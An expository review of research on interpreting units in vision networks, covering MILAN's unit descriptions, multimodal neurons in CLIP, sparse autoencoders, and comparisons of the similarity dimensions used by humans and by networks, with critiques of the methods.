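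Units in a network trained from scratch can also change their concepts. In a scene network, two units matched "road" before they matched "car" and "airplane". Roads don't look like cars, but cars stand on them, and roughly the same is true of airplanes and runways. A search at an intermediate stage might have found "road OR car", either because the two share a place or because a coarse mask covered both the car and the road beneath it.

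### Descriptions in ordinary language

Network Dissection could only label units with concepts from a fixed list. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which generates a short phrase to describe each unit. For example, it can describe a unit that responds to grass only when animals are nearby as "grass around animals".

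MILAN learned from human-written descriptions. Workers saw the 15 images that most strongly activated a unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and described in one sentence what the regions showed. Three workers described each of about 20,000 units in seven networks. Four of these were image classifiers, two were image generators and one was DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them together instead of sliding filters over the image. Each DINO unit gives one value per patch, so it also produces a map.

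For a set of highlighted regions $E$, MILAN chooses the description $d$ with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2.$$

The first term measures how likely a person would be to write $d$ about these regions, and the second measures how likely a person would be to write it about any unit. Subtracting the second term helps specific phrases, which people rarely write about units in general. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.05 in general, while "grass around animals" has probabilities of 0.04 and 0.0001. The scores are then −1.70 and −1.38, so the longer phrase scores higher even though people would write it less often.

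To test MILAN on networks it had not learned from, Hernandez and colleagues compared its phrases with those of the human annotators. They measured the similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words in two texts.

| Network and training labels | MILAN | Network Dissection | Mu and Andreas's formulas | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
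| AlexNet, scenes | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, objects | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, scenes | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The near-zero scores for the formulas are not strong evidence against them. The formulas combined at most three concepts from a small vocabulary, and a string such as "water OR river AND NOT blue" doesn't resemble a sentence, even if it picks out the right pixels.

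The last column matters more for the 2020 hand sorting, for which Mu and Andreas reported no measure of agreement. People agreed least about the ResNet trained on scenes, which is the most similar of these four networks to the one in the 2020 study. Different descriptions can still lead to the same verdict, since "beds" and "bedroom furniture" could both lead someone to call a group related in meaning. But "beds" and "flat surfaces" would lead to different verdicts, and units 15 and 39 in the 2020 appendix show how close those two descriptions can be.

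MILAN's descriptions matched people's descriptions better than people's descriptions matched one another. This may be because MILAN's phrases were typical and short, averaging 2.7 words compared with 4.5 for the human descriptions. A typical phrase can be moderately close to everyone's wording without being the most accurate one.

### Are units without labels harder to describe?

Human descriptions of DINO's units have an agreement score of 0.23, within the range for the four classifiers. When Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN only on convolutional networks and tested it on DINO, it scored 0.34, about as well as in the other tests on unfamiliar architectures. DINO's units, which developed without labels, were therefore roughly as easy to describe as units that developed with them.

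The words people used suggest the same thing. In DINO's last layer, 52% of the words were nouns and 7.5% were adjectives. In the last layers of the four classifiers, 46% to 48% were nouns and 5.5% to 17.6% were adjectives. One would expect more adjectives from DINO if its units responded mainly to visual properties. But "stripes", "dots" and "pattern" are also nouns, so the count can't separate objects from textures.

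This may not contradict the 2017 finding that self-supervised networks have few object units, because the two studies measured different things. DINO is also newer, has a different architecture and was trained on ImageNet photographs, so the difference could come from the method, the architecture or the images. Neither study sorted the units of a self-supervised network into the classes that Mu and Andreas used, so they don't show whether such a network has fewer groups of concepts with related names.

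In 2017, Zhou and colleagues had already used captions to train a ResNet-18 from scratch on COCO, a set of photographs with five captions each. They trained it together with a second network that produced the captions word by word. Many object units emerged in the last convolutional layer. This fits the idea that units form around whatever the task requires, since captions usually name the objects in a picture. But a unit could recognise each named object by its appearance, so the result doesn't show that language makes a unit group things by meaning.

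### Dog faces and cupcakes

Hernandez and colleagues illustrate a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, which they describe as perceptually similar but fundamentally different. MILAN's description of the unit leaves out the cupcakes. Anyone who relied on it would think the unit responds to a single kind of thing rather than to different things that look alike, so freely written descriptions don't remove the need to inspect the images.

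Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether units with mixed descriptions affect a classifier's accuracy. They described every unit in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and measured the greatest distance in meaning between any two words in each description. Then they removed units 2% at a time, starting with those whose words were furthest apart. Accuracy fell much less than when they removed units at random. When they instead started with units whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions, accuracy fell faster than with random removal.

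This seems to show that units with unrelated concepts contribute less. However, units with dissimilar words in their descriptions were most common in late layers, and units with adjectives were most common in early ones. All later layers depend on the early ones, so damage to early layers may spread further. A fairer test would compare mixed and coherent units within one layer. Word distance also misses units like the one for dog faces and cupcakes, because MILAN named only one of the two.

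### One thing in photographs, drawings and writing

CLIP learned to match images with their accompanying text. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found single units in CLIP that respond to photographs, drawings and written names of the same thing. The best-known unit responds to Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, photographs of spiders and the written word "spider".

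Such units are the strongest candidates for grouping by more than appearance. A photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" share almost no colours, textures or shapes, so no single visible property can explain why one unit responds to both. The unit for vertical rails, by contrast, responds to a cradle, a bus and a fire escape because rails appear in all three.

The unit still may not represent a meaning. CLIP's training images include signs, covers and packaging with words on them, and the accompanying text often repeats those words. The letters in "spider" are therefore another visual pattern that predicts the word, like eight legs. The unit could respond to the letters, the legs and the red costume separately.

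Hernandez and colleagues showed in a separate experiment that a network can learn to use written words without captions. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units they examined as responding to text. Accuracy was 69.9% on test images without names and 58.8% on test images with randomly chosen names in the corner. Removing 13 of the text units raised accuracy on the images with random names by 4.9 percentage points. The network had learned to associate certain letter shapes with certain classes, and it had no other access to language.

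CLIP makes a similar mistake on a larger scale. Hernandez and colleagues cite an example from Goh and colleagues in which the model classifies an apple with "iPod" written on it as an iPod. The written name outweighs the object's appearance, as one would expect if both add to the same score. The model doesn't need to understand what an iPod is to make this mistake.

Testing units on new words would help to separate the explanations. If a unit for spiders has learned particular letter shapes, it should respond to "spider" in familiar typefaces and perhaps to "spade", but not to "tarantula" or to the word for spider in another language. If it responds to all names for spiders but not to "spade", letter shapes can't be the whole explanation. Captions may still have linked each name to pictures of spiders during training, so the best test words are ones that rarely appear in images.

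Recognising one thing in several forms is also different from grouping several things. If a unit responded to photographs, drawings and names of sinks, its response wouldn't depend on a particular look, but this wouldn't show that it groups sinks with toilets and bathtubs. The Spider-Man unit comes closer to a group because a spider and a man in costume are different things. However, they are related by a name and a story rather than by kind, so the group would fail a strict "is a kind of" test.

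### Features that are not units

Since a single unit often responds to unrelated things, researchers have looked for better descriptions in combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. If $x$ is the list of activations at one position, it finds values $f_j \ge 0$ and fixed directions $d_j$ so that

$$x \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j .$$

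Training usually reduces the error of this approximation together with a penalty on the size of the values $f_j$, so most of these values are zero for any given image. Each direction $d_j$ assigns a weight to every unit in the layer, so a feature is a pattern across many units. For example, if a unit responds to both bookcases and fire stations, the autoencoder might assign them to different features that both involve that unit.

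Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of units match far fewer concepts than single units do, but carefully chosen mixtures may match concepts better.

A large set of features could contain both broad and narrow categories, with one feature for animals and others for dogs and cats. *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to study hierarchy in vision models, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) examines whether the resulting hierarchies are meaningful. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) evaluates the autoencoders with annotated concepts, which Network Dissection had used to judge single units.

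A hierarchy of features wouldn't by itself show grouping by meaning. Suppose one feature is active in nearly all pictures of dogs, cats and horses, and narrower features are active for each animal. The broad feature could represent either animals or fur, and the hierarchy would look the same because nearly all the pictured animals have fur. Testing the feature on pictures of fish, snakes and fur coats would help show which it represents. Large sets of categories such as ImageNet's include many such exceptions, and responses to these are better evidence than an average match with WordNet.

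Researchers also choose the number of features. With a small set, the autoencoder may have to use one feature for all dogs, while with a larger set it can have one for each breed. Whether a feature counts as broad or narrow therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, just as how a unit is classified depends on the maximum length of its formula. A result for a feature also can't be assumed to hold for the units it draws on. A layer could contain a clear direction for bathroom fixtures even if none of its units responded to fixtures as a group.

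### Meaning and look in human and network judgments

Similarity judgments offer another way to compare people with networks. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner and colleagues (2024) looked for the separate properties, or dimensions, behind such judgments. They applied the same analysis to human judgments of object images and to a network trained to classify natural images. Dimensions related to meaning dominated in the human data, while the network's dimensions were mainly visual.

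In models of this kind, each image has a value on every dimension, and the similarity of images $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k v_{ik}\, v_{jk},$$

where $v_{ik}$ is the value of image $i$ on dimension $k$. A simple invented case with two dimensions, "white" and "found in bathrooms", shows why it helps to separate them.

| | Sink: white | Sink: bathroom | Toilet: white | Toilet: bathroom | Similarity |
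|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Network | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

The sink and the toilet are as similar in the network as they are to the person, but for different reasons. Comparing only the total similarities would show perfect agreement. Mahner and colleagues found something like this. Many of the network's dimensions seemed at first to match human ones, but a direct comparison showed that they were only approximations. They lacked the consistency one would expect of a dimension for a single visual or semantic property.

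The network had learned from category labels, so labels evidently don't make a network's dimensions mainly semantic. A network can learn to give the right category name by combining visual properties. This may also help explain why networks grouped cow-shaped mugs with ordinary mugs in the experiments with look-alikes.

The result agrees with the 2020 sorting in one respect. All 78 units that Mu and Andreas classed as having a shared look or both properties were, by their account, perceptual abstractions. But the result concerns dimensions, and a dimension can draw on many units at once, so a mainly visual set of dimensions doesn't rule out single units that group by meaning. People also had to decide which dimensions were visual and which were semantic, which is hard for the same reason as it is with units.
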